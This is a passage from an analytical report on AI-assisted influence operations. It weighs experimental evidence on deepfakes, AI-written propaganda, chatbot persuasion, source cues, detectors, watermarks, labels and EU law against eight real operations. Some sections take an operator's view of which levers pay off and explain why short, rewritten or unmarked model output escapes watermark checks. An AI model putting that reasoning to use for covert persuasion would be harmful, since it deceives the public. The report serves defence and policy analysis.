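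In *The Turing Reel*, Runway's January 2026 test of its own video model, 1,043 people classified 57.1 per cent of clips correctly. Runway concluded that over 90 per cent of participants could not reliably tell real video from generated video, because only 99 classified at least 15 of 20 clips correctly. But that score is hard to reach for people with only a slight ability to tell the difference. If every participant had a 57.1 per cent chance of being right on each clip, about 83 would have reached it by luck. The result suggests that most people can tell the difference a little, but it doesn't show that a tenth of them can do so well.

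In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested how well 172 people aged 18 to 30 could tell real faces and voices from AI-generated ones. Participants judged 65.5 per cent of faces correctly, but only 54.0 per cent of voices. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right about a voice. Someone who feels certain that a leaked recording like the one in Slovakia is genuine therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

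An operator cares less about how accurately people tell real from fake than about how often they accept fakes compared with real material. People in these tests reject a lot of real material, so even a perfect fake would fool only some of them. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), for example, 87 viewers judged 57 per cent of the clips generated from a text prompt to be real, compared with 64 per cent of the real footage.

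| Material | Fakes taken for real | Genuine items taken for real | Most a perfect fake could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a text prompt (*Synthetic Realities*) | 57% | 64% | 1.1 times |
| Cloned voices (Ivory and colleagues) | 49% | 56% | 1.2 times |
| Video from a still image (Runway) | 44% | 58% | 1.3 times |
| Still faces (Ivory and colleagues) | 43% | 74% | 1.7 times |

Fake faces have the most room to become more realistic, but the 65.5 per cent accuracy in the table's source may be unusually high. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1 per cent.

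In all these tests, researchers told participants that some items were fake. Ivory and colleagues point out that this makes participants more suspicious than usual, so fakes probably pass as real more often in a social media feed. That would leave even less to gain from making them more realistic. But judging a clip of a glacier to be real is very different from believing a claim about a politician, which other experiments have tested more directly.

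### Video against text

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether a fake recording of a scandal convinces more people than a written report of it, as it should if a recording carries the authority of the person in it. With help from industry partners and a professional actor, they ran two experiments in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. In the first, participants viewed an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, a fake audio clip or text.

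The video deceived 42 per cent of those who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis. The video made people's feelings about Warren slightly more negative than the other versions did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The video also did not do significantly more damage than an ordinary attack advertisement.

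This experiment comes close to testing the two views against each other, because it kept the message constant and varied only its form. The result counts against the view that realism matters. However, the experiment covered only one scandal about one politician and used the technology of 2020. The text version also looked like a news story, which may have given it some credibility that a stranger's allegation wouldn't have.

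In the second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. While 21 per cent spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, 89 per cent spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. The clips also differed in quality, but the researchers found that more sensational fakes were easier to recognise. An operator may therefore gain more by choosing a believable claim than by making the video look more realistic.

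Participants also doubted real footage that hurt their own side. Half of the Republicans, but only a fifth of the Democrats, believed a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. This supports the liar's dividend argument, because when a politician disowns a real video, some supporters will already doubt it.

Genuine video is more believable than text but only slightly more persuasive. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested 72 real clips, made up of 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each clip, 7,609 Americans either watched it, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing. Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the events had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second,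 but moved attitudes towards the message by only 0.08 and 0.11.

The transcripts moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with seeing nothing, so those last figures mean that video roughly doubled a small effect. Wittenberg and colleagues add that a transcript is dull to read, so a well-written article might close some of the gap.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, which reports experiments with 2,215 people, offers one possible reason why video helped real clips but not the fake Warren scandal. Participants were better at recognising both authentic and fabricated speeches when they could see and hear them. Video gives viewers more evidence that a real speech is authentic, but also more chances to notice mistakes in a fake one.

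As deepfakes improve, their mistakes should disappear, and a perfect one would look just like a real clip. The 2021 results are then a reasonable guide to how a perfect deepfake would compare with a written fake. They suggest that people would be clearly more likely to believe the event happened, and slightly more likely to be persuaded. The increase in belief could still matter a great deal if the claim is about an event that people act on at once, such as an explosion or a candidate's withdrawal.

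In an experiment described by PsyPost, deepfakes lowered viewers' opinions of the politicians they showed but did not change viewers' broader political beliefs. For example, a fake video of Nancy Pelosi did not lead American viewers to support the Capitol riot. People who already disliked the politicians hardly changed their ratings, because those ratings were very low to begin with.

### Propaganda written by a language model

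In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They chose six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each topic. The prompt contained a sentence or two from the original article, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. A sample of 8,221 Americans read some of the articles in December 2021 and said whether they agreed with the main claims.

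| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unedited | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, with better-written prompts | 52.7% |

The last figure probably overstates the model's performance, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best of three articles on each topic, and the highest of three scores is partly luck. A propagandist would have to choose before publishing, or pay for a survey. The rest of the table supports the more modest conclusion that even a model from 2020 could write propaganda about as well as the people governments had apparently been paying to write it. That was not a high standard, since only 38.7 per cent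 of readers found the originals trustworthy.

An increase of 23 points from one short article is very large for political persuasion. The topics help to explain it. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico, and few Americans would have had a firm opinion about that. This fits the exception that Simon and Altay make for subjects people know little about. The researchers also asked for opinions right after people read the article, before anyone had time to forget it or hear a reply.

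*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a working operation, DC Weekly, the fake Washington newspaper that spread the story about Zelensky's yachts. Until September 2023 the site's operators mostly copied articles word for word from sites such as RT and the Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan outlet. On 20 September they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The paper compares DC Weekly's articles from before and after the change, using a collection of 22,889 from April to November of that year.

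Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. The mix of topics also became broader. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and higher when it spreads across several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site could now add its own slant to neutral reports from mainstream outlets, whereas before it had needed sources that were already slanted. Leaked prompt fragments show that the operators also used AI to score articles for importance, probably to help decide which to publish.

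To test persuasion, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. A sample of this size could miss a small difference. Hamas's attack on Israel also complicates the comparison, because it came less than three weeks after the site adopted AI and changed the news the site had to cover.

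AI therefore let DC Weekly publish more articles without making each one more persuasive. The extra articles are useful if they bring in readers or make the site look like a real newspaper. The survey couldn't test whether they make the site look real, because participants saw only articles about the war and never browsed a front page that also had crime and domestic news.

### Publishers and sharers

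A trusted channel might help an operator by bringing an audience and by making that audience more willing to believe. Experiments that change only an article's apparent source test only the second effect, and their results fit poorly with a simple version of the view that a lack of trusted channels limits influence operations.

In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 562 Americans 24 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half true and half false. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web domain in small grey type, and a third saw both the domain and a large banner with the publisher's logo. The groups were equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, and equally discriminating about which they would share. A second study with 1,845 people found no difference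 between the grey type and the banner. Everyone in that study saw a publisher, so the evidence that naming one makes no difference comes only from the smaller study.

The researchers suspected that readers usually learn little from a publisher's name that they can't guess from the headline. Trusted outlets mostly publish plausible headlines, and distrusted outlets publish more implausible ones. In a further experiment, 2,007 people rated 30 headlines with or without the publisher's name. The name made little difference when the headline was about as plausible as readers would expect from the outlet. But a trusted name raised belief in headlines that people otherwise found implausible, and a distrusted name lowered belief in plausible ones.

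The sample contained few implausible headlines from respectable outlets, since those outlets seldom publish things that sound untrue. But a hijacker would use a respectable outlet to publish just such a claim, as the AP's hijackers did in 2013. The average result therefore counts against the idea that a trusted outlet makes every message more convincing, while the exception supports the narrower fear that a hijacked outlet could make an implausible message more convincing.

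The person who shares an article may matter more than the outlet that published it. In the Media Insight Project's *‘Who Shared It?’* (2017), 1,454 American adults saw a Facebook post linking to an article about diabetes. The sharer was one of eight public figures, including Oprah Winfrey and the US surgeon general, and each participant had already said whether they trusted that person. The article was always the same, but its banner named either the Associated Press or the fictional DailyNewsReview.com.

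| Share who thought the article got its facts right | Trusted sharer | Distrusted sharer |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 52% | 32% |
| Invented outlet | 49% | 37% |

A trusted sharer added 20 points in one row and 12 in the other. Averaged over the two kinds of sharer, the real news agency did no better than the invented one. Most people hadn't noticed which outlet it was, as only 19 per cent could name it afterwards, while 51 per cent remembered who had shared the article. For the AP version, a trusted sharer also raised willingness to pass the article on from 23 to 38 per cent. An article about diabetes is hardly controversial, though, and people might check the publisher more carefully if the claim surprised them.

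If this pattern holds for politics, a popular commentator's account could be more useful to an operator than a small newspaper's, even if both have the same number of followers. It would also explain why operators copy a newspaper's design for a fake site, since many readers won't notice that the outlet is unfamiliar if someone they trust sent them the link.

Other experiments generally find that credibility cues modestly increase how credible people think a message is. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 18 experiments with 14,188 participants, found an average increase of 0.31 standard deviations. This means that about 62 per cent of people who see a cue rate the message as more credible than the average person who doesn't see one. Cues about the source had a larger effect than endorsements from other users.

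*The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 20,477 people. Sources from a participant's own political side made misinformation more convincing only if they were also highly credible. Showing the number of likes, whether high or low, made people less susceptible to misinformation than showing no number. An operator who buys fake likes may gain more from their effect on a platform's ranking than from their effect on readers.

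### Conversations with a chatbot

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written arguments generally moved people's attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The study found no sign that tailoring the message to the person, or letting the person discuss it with the AI, worked better than a single generic message, even though a chatbot, unlike an article, can answer a person's particular objections.

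Two larger projects from 2025 found stronger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Conversations with the models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message, while personalisation added little. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points.

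These are large effects for political persuasion, but the researchers paid people to take part. An operator has to find people who will talk to a stranger's chatbot about politics without being paid. Suppose the Port Ellery operators message 10,000 residents, and one in a hundred replies and stays for the whole discussion. If the discussion makes each of these 100 people ten percentage points more likely to vote against the lease, the operators gain 10 votes. A post that 5,000 residents see would gain as many if it made each of them only 0.2 points more likely to do so.

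The people who reply would also differ from the paid participants. Some would be lonely or curious, and others would already oppose the lease and enjoy the company. A chatbot that people already use avoids the recruitment problem, but the operator would then have to influence what somebody else's chatbot says.

### Persuasion varies less than reach

Dividing the better result by the worse one makes these experiments roughly comparable with differences in reach.

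| Change | Results compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video instead of fake text (Barari and colleagues) | 42% and 42% deceived | 1.0 |
| Associated Press instead of an invented outlet (Media Insight Project) | On average, 42% and 43% thought the facts were right | 1.0 |
| Best AI articles instead of the original propaganda (Goldstein and colleagues) | Agreement up by 28 and 23 points | 1.2 |
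| Trusted sharer instead of a distrusted one (Media Insight Project) | 52% and 32%, or 49% and 37%, thought the facts were right | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Genuine video instead of a transcript (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Attitudes moved by about 0.15 and 0.07 standard deviations, or 0.25 and 0.14 | 1.8 to 2.1 |

If an operator had all of these advantages and their effects multiplied, a message would be about four times as effective per viewer. By comparison, the most-seen of Rybar's six tweets had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-seen. On a logarithmic scale, that difference is more than five times the combined range of everything in the table.

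This comparison is biased against persuasion because it compares the extremes of six tweets with averages over many people and messages. It also assumes access to an account with 600,000 followers, which few operators can get. A more realistic increase would be from 827 followers, the number the smallest of those accounts had, to the 20,000 of a Telegram channel about the size of the larger ones behind the International Burke Institute. If views rose in proportion to followers, they would still increase 24-fold.

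Persuasion can also vary more than the table suggests. About 79 per cent of participants failed to spot the fake Clinton clip, roughly seven times the 11 per cent who failed to spot the fake Trump resignation. A message may also have no effect, in which case reaching more people does not help. The operator's choice of claim can therefore matter more than any of the changes in the table, but operators have never needed AI to choose a plausible lie.

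Reach also has a ceiling, especially in a small place. If 60,000 people in and around Port Ellery could see the memo and only 2,000 do, the operators could still multiply their audience by 30, so a channel would help them far more than a better fake. Once 15,000 people have seen it, the audience can only grow fourfold, which is about the same gain as all the improvements in persuasion combined. Beyond that point, the message limits the operation more than reach does. Most of the fake-account networks that OpenAI and Anthropic have described are far from that point, but a state broadcaster or a national campaign might be close to it.

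### What forced exposure hides

In nearly all these experiments, participants had to look at the message, whereas in a feed they could have scrolled past it. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who come across a claim would stop to read it as text, and 10 per cent would stop to watch it as a video. If both versions convince the same share of those who stop, the video convinces five times as many people. An experiment in which everyone has to look at the message would find no difference between the two versions.

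David Rand, one of the researchers who compared video with transcripts, suggested in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video might catch people's attention more often without being more persuasive once they are watching. His colleague Ben Tappin added that a small advantage could grow quickly on a platform like TikTok, where video reaches many people. The deepfakes of Canadian influencers may have gained viewers in this way, even if the influencers' faces didn't make the argument more persuasive.

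The same problem affects experiments on publishers. People who follow the *Gazette* see its posts whether or not its name makes a claim more believable. The null result for publishers therefore removes credibility as a reason to value a channel, but an operator who takes over a popular page could still gain a large advantage from its audience.

Forced-exposure experiments also reach a different audience from real campaigns. Researchers usually recruit a cross-section of the public, but operators reach whoever follows, searches or shares. The Russian posts of 2016, for example, mainly reached people who already favoured Trump. An effect measured on undecided people in a survey may be close to zero among the committed supporters who see most of the real posts.

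Experiments also differ from real campaigns in duration. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* includes a review of ten years of experiments published in the journal *PNAS* that showed people something and then asked for their decisions or opinions, with a median exposure of 101 seconds. Real audiences may see a claim 20 times over several months, along with corrections and much unrelated news. Repetition could make the effect larger than in the laboratory and competing information could make it smaller, so it isn't obvious whether experiments overstate or understate it.

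### Varying realism and channel together

Hardly any of this work varies both the quality of a fake and the channel that carries it in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether one can substitute for the other. The hijackings suggest that a trusted name can make up for a crude message on a news account, but perhaps not on television.

Researchers could test the effects of realism and source with an imitation social media feed. They would first ask several thousand people which news outlets they follow, and some weeks later invite them to try a new app. Each person would scroll freely through posts that included an invented but harmless claim, such as a plan to rename a railway station. The claim would appear in either a crude or a convincing video, posted by either an unknown account or an outlet the person follows. The app would record whether each person stopped at the video, watched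 it or shared it, and a survey the next day would ask about the station among other subjects. The researchers would then tell everyone that the claim was false.

The most informative result would be how much the gain in belief from realism differs between the two channels. If the convincing video gained ten percentage points of belief over the crude one on the unknown account, but only one point on the familiar outlet, a trusted channel would substitute for realism. If the gain was larger on the familiar outlet, an operator would want both. By the rule of thumb for comparing two rates, detecting a five-point difference when about 40 per cent of people believe a claim takes about 1,500 people in each group. The difference between two gains has twice the variance, so detecting a five-point difference between them would take about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or more than 12,000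 in all. Showing each person several claims would reduce the number of people needed.

An imitation feed can't reproduce a platform's recommendations or months of resharing, so testing with one would still reveal little about N. To study N, a newspaper could publish true but little-known local stories, some with a lifelike AI presenter and some with an obviously artificial one, while the researchers posted similar stories from new accounts. If the lifelike videos from new accounts regularly got more viewers than the artificial ones on the newspaper's page, that would be strong evidence against the view that channels matter most.

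## Whether detectors, labels and watermarks reach these operations

Content-focused defences act on the item itself rather than the route it takes to an audience. An editor at the *Port Ellery Gazette* could run a leaked recording through a detector, look for a watermark or check its signed history. A platform could label it "AI-generated". These measures hinder the operators only if the tool works on that item and someone notices the result and behaves differently because of it.

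### Detectors outside the laboratory

Developers build a statistical detector by training a model on many files marked real or fake. The model learns small traces that separate the two groups, such as a texture left by a particular image generator, and gives each new file a score. The operator chooses the score above which to call a file fake. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media, found that these traces affect the score more than the content of the fake does. A detector can therefore miss fakes from a generator absent from its training data, and anything that blurs the traces also lowers its accuracy.

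*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 high-quality deepfake images and aimed to reproduce real conditions. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60 per cent. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Ordinary JPEG compression could lower the scores significantly.

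Detectors did a little better on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, report that the best commercial detector was right 82 per cent of the time and three open-source ones 61 to 69 per cent. They then reached 81 per cent with a simple open-source method by choosing better training settings, so some of the gap was due to poor tuning. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), the accuracy of leading detectors falls towards chance on a collection of images that had already deceived people.

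*Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) tested eight leading detectors and found that accuracy fell from 99 per cent on a standard laboratory collection to 69 per cent on real-world material. Extreme lighting and unusual head positions reduced accuracy by 15 per cent. Filters, heavy skin smoothing and comments scrolling across the picture, all common on social media, reduced it further.

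A detector with 82 per cent accuracy is much more useful to a reporter checking one suspicious recording than to a platform scanning every video. Suppose a platform scans 100,000 videos, of which 100 are deepfakes, and the detector is right 82 per cent of the time about both fake and genuine videos. It flags 82 deepfakes and 17,982 genuine videos, so fewer than one flagged video in 200 is fake. If a reporter thinks a recording is as likely to be fake as real and the detector flags it, the reporter can go from 50 to 82 per cent confidence that it is fake. Few newspapers would print an accusation of forgery on that basis alone.

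### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model puts into content while generating it, so detection doesn't have to rely on accidental traces. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which watermarks text. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally uses a random number to pick one. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the previous few words. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can check how well the words fit it.

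As a simplified example, suppose ordinary text agrees with the key at half of these free choices, and watermarked text at 70 per cent of them. A watermarked post with 20 free choices would agree at about 14. About 6 per cent of human posts would agree at 14 or more by chance, so this is weak evidence of a watermark. A watermarked article with 200 free choices would agree at about 140, and fewer than one human article in 100 million would match that.

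Many social media posts are therefore too short to check for a watermark. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that the drafters of the EU's code on AI content discussed a length threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. The Rybar operator who got seven tweets from one prompt might have received a reply long enough to carry a watermark, but once six accounts had posted one tweet each, every tweet would have been too short to check.

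The watermark also fails if someone rewrites the whole text. It is weak in factual passages, which leave the model little choice of words, and in human writing that the model has only proofread. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic can check for Claude's involvement but not for ChatGPT's. A positive result doesn't distinguish an article that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited.

A signed provenance record is a note on a file's origin. The camera or program that makes the file attaches the note and signs it cryptographically. If anyone later changes the file or the note, the signature no longer matches. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use it, and Anthropic is adding these records to image files that Claude produces.

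The record is attached to the file without changing the picture itself, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and a platform that discards a file's metadata on upload discards the record too. Viewers learn a picture's origin only if the program attaches the record, the platforms on the way keep it, and the last platform displays it. If each step happened 70 per cent of the time, viewers would see the record for about a third of AI pictures. Platforms also have a commercial reason not to display it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of whether and how platforms label AI material under EU law, cites research in which engagement fell for labelled content.

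Watermarks and signed records can show that an AI tool made something, but their absence shows very little. An operator can run a model that adds no marks, or hire an actor instead of using AI. A genuine photograph may also have lost its signed record.

### What viewers do with a label

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Some people saw the post alone and others saw it with a label. Labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other.

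How much a label lowered belief depended on its wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that said the image was made with AI and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. But the plain "AI-generated" label hardly changed how likely people said they were to share or like the post, so it might do little to hinder an operation that depends on sharing.

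Labelling written arguments as AI-generated did not measurably change their persuasiveness in one experiment. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about two points, or a fifth of the effect.

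About 95 per cent of the people who saw the label believed that an AI was the author, so ignoring the label doesn't explain this result. Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which few people have firm views, so that any effect of the label would be easier to detect. They warn that their messages relied on logic and evidence, and that a label might weaken a personal story more. Calling the model an "expert" may also have made it seem more credible, which a real disclosure label wouldn't do.

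The two results are consistent if labels matter when an item is presented as evidence. A picture of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made it removes the reason to believe it. An argument for paying student athletes is just as strong whether a person or an AI wrote it. Much of the AI-written material in known influence operations consists of comments and opinion articles, which are more like the argument than the picture.

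Warning viewers that a video is fake may leave some of its influence intact, even though labels should help most with video. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes in which someone confessed to a crime or a moral offence. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. The three experiments were small, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, according to a summary of the paper in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. People judging a stranger from one video also have little else to go on, so the effect could be weaker for a well-known politician. But in the experiment on deepfakes of politicians that PsyPost describes, the fakes did damage even when viewers suspected them, and fact-checks did not fully repair it.

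Labels also affect the items that don't carry them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some posts have a warning, people find the others more credible, and that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews work on AI labels, describes a study that found the same problem. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but people became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with a labelled image.

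The Debrief reports an experiment in which disclosing AI use made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. That result conflicts with what Wittenberg and colleagues found for images, and I would not base a policy on it alone.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI, to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers, the people and organisations that use generative AI professionally, must tell the public when they publish a deepfake, or AI-written text that informs people about matters of public interest. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a large provider that fails to add the marks as €15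 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June, explains how to comply. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that the European Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate in July, and that providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark checks work together. By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations have signed the code.

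The providers' duty is more useful against covert operators because it doesn't depend on their honesty. If the Port Ellery operators use a model that adds watermarks, their articles will carry the watermark even if they don't want it. The deployers' duty requires the operators to disclose that their articles are AI-generated, and people who invent seven foreign correspondents are unlikely to do that.

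The law also has several gaps. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exempt AI-written text from the visible label if someone has reviewed its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, so a spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. An editor who checks a planted article properly but misses the false identity behind it can therefore print it without a label. Reed Smith adds that platforms and broadcasters that only distribute other people's AI content are not deployers, and that open-source models which are not complete AI systems fall outside Article 50. An operator can download such a model and run it without any watermark.

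The EU's Digital Services Act covers some of what the AI Act misses. It lists measures that very large platforms may take against serious risks, including prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not they were made with AI. That would include a recording of a speech from which someone had cut the word "not".

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that Congress passed neither of two labelling bills introduced in 2023. California passed an AI Transparency Act in 2024 with provisions for "clear, conspicuous" disclosure on AI-generated images, video and audio.

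American campaigns often don't disclose their use of AI, and anonymous foreign operators have even less reason to do so. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos for that year's elections made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month.

### Eight operations under today's rules

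A fairer test of these defences is to imagine that they had all been in place during known operations. The table assumes that the December 2026 EU rules applied everywhere and that operators who used AI chose a large company's model with working marks. Both assumptions favour the defences. The last column is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Operation | Would a content tool apply? | Who might notice? | Likely difference |
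|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press hijacking, 2013 | No, the hackers needed one sentence | Nobody | None |
| Streaming services in the UAE, 2023 | Yes, to the AI newsreader | Investigators | None, as the hackers announced the hack |
| Slovak recording, 2023 | Yes, if the mark survived poor sound | Fact-checkers | Faster exposure, probably the same result |
| Harris hit-and-run video, 2024 | No, a real woman spoke | Nobody | None |
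| Fish Food tweets | Barely, as each was so short | Almost nobody | None |
| Bogus Bylines articles | Partly, depending on how much ChatGPT wrote | An editor who checked | Some rejections |
| Dark Clark's school story | No, the event was real | Nobody | None |
| Deepfaked influencers in Canada | Yes | Viewers and platforms | Possibly far fewer plays |

A provenance record could even help an operator. If the woman in the Harris video had spoken into a camera that signs its recordings, the record would have correctly confirmed that the footage was unaltered, but it would not have shown whether the accident took place. The photographs from the school event in Peru would also have passed as unaltered.

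In Slovakia a readable watermark could have replaced much of AFP's six-hour analysis, and fact-checkers might have announced by late afternoon that an AI tool had made the voices. But Harabin and Marček had already posted the recording by then, and neither would have had to display the result. If the recording had carried no watermark, people who wanted to believe the election was rigged could have cited that as evidence that it was real.

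The Iranian articles are the best example of where a content tool might have closed off a channel. They were long enough for a watermark check, and an editor could have run one before publication. But many honest freelancers use AI to polish their English, and a watermark can't distinguish their articles from an invented correspondent's. An outlet that rejected every marked article would have stopped some of the operation's work and a lot of legitimate work too. Daily Kos's open community section had no editor to run the check.

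Labels have the best chance against the Canadian network, because a feed magnifies small changes in how viewers respond. In the earlier example of a feed that tests each video on larger and larger groups, a label that reduced the pass rate from 20 to 15 per cent would cut the average from 4,500 plays to about 2,400. It is uncertain whether labels have that effect, because studies disagree about how they affect engagement. TikTok could settle the question by labelling a random half of such videos and comparing how long people watch each half.

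A platform that knows enough to label this network could also remove it, which would do more than labeling it. The McGill researchers found the accounts by their shared habits, so detecting the fakes was useful mainly as evidence about the accounts.

Five of the eight cases would have gone ahead much as they did even under generous assumptions about detectors, labels and watermarks, and a sixth, in Slovakia, would probably have ended the same way. These cases suggest where the tools fall short, but they were chosen for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

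### Journalists, courts and fraud victims

Supporters of these tools can reply that they were always meant to do more than stop propaganda. The Commission's guidelines list researchers, journalists, regulators and civil society groups among the people who should benefit from machine-readable marks. A reporter who already suspects a recording needs an answer only about that file, so it doesn't matter here that most propaganda carries no mark.

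Content Credentials could also help fraud victims. In a scam that OpenAI called False Witness, fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier scams, and used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar association membership card. If the image had carried a Content Credential, a suspicious client could have checked it and learned that the card was made with an AI tool. This assumes that the messaging app kept the credential and that the client knew to look for it, so a tool that checked incoming images automatically would help more people.

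Courts need stronger evidence than most detectors provide. If 82 per cent confidence is too little for a newspaper, it is too little for a criminal conviction. A clear watermark in a long text, or a valid signature from a known camera, can be much stronger evidence. The signature could also help against the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to disown a genuine recording that carries one.

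People whose faces operators steal may have the strongest claim to these tools. Cole Bennett needed to show followers and platforms that he had not said the words in the videos, even if the videos had no effect on Albertan politics. But the experiments on warnings suggest that proving a video is fake won't undo all the harm to someone's reputation, so victims need platforms to remove the fakes as well as label them.

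This reply is a convincing case for using the tools to help particular people in particular disputes, but it doesn't support the claim that labelling AI content will protect a country from influence operations.

### Bans by AI developers

AI companies can also act before content is produced, by refusing requests and closing operators' accounts. These measures can affect a campaign even if its output is too short to watermark or too ordinary to label. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

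A model's refusal doesn't necessarily stop an operation, as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi showed. OpenAI warns that operators may use different models at different stages. A banned user can also use somebody else's account. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Bans also tend to come late. The articles by invented journalists that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had been appearing since July 2025, and closing the ChatGPT accounts did not remove any of them. But OpenAI also published the false names, which allowed Middle East Monitor to find the authors' pages and take them down. No watermark or label had led it to do so in more than a year.

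## What protecting channels can and cannot do

Channel-focused defences target how content reaches an audience rather than the content itself. The *Port Ellery Gazette* needs different protections against a stolen login, an invented contributor and a copy of its website, while only the platforms can remove the fake accounts that share the memo. There is very good evidence that login protections work, but almost none that corrections and retractions do.

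### Locking the account

Phishing is a common way to take over an account. The operators email the *Gazette*'s staff a link to a copy of Facebook's login page, and a more convincing copy fools more editors. An editor who is fooled types in the password and the six-digit code from a text message, and the operators enter both on the real site before the code expires.

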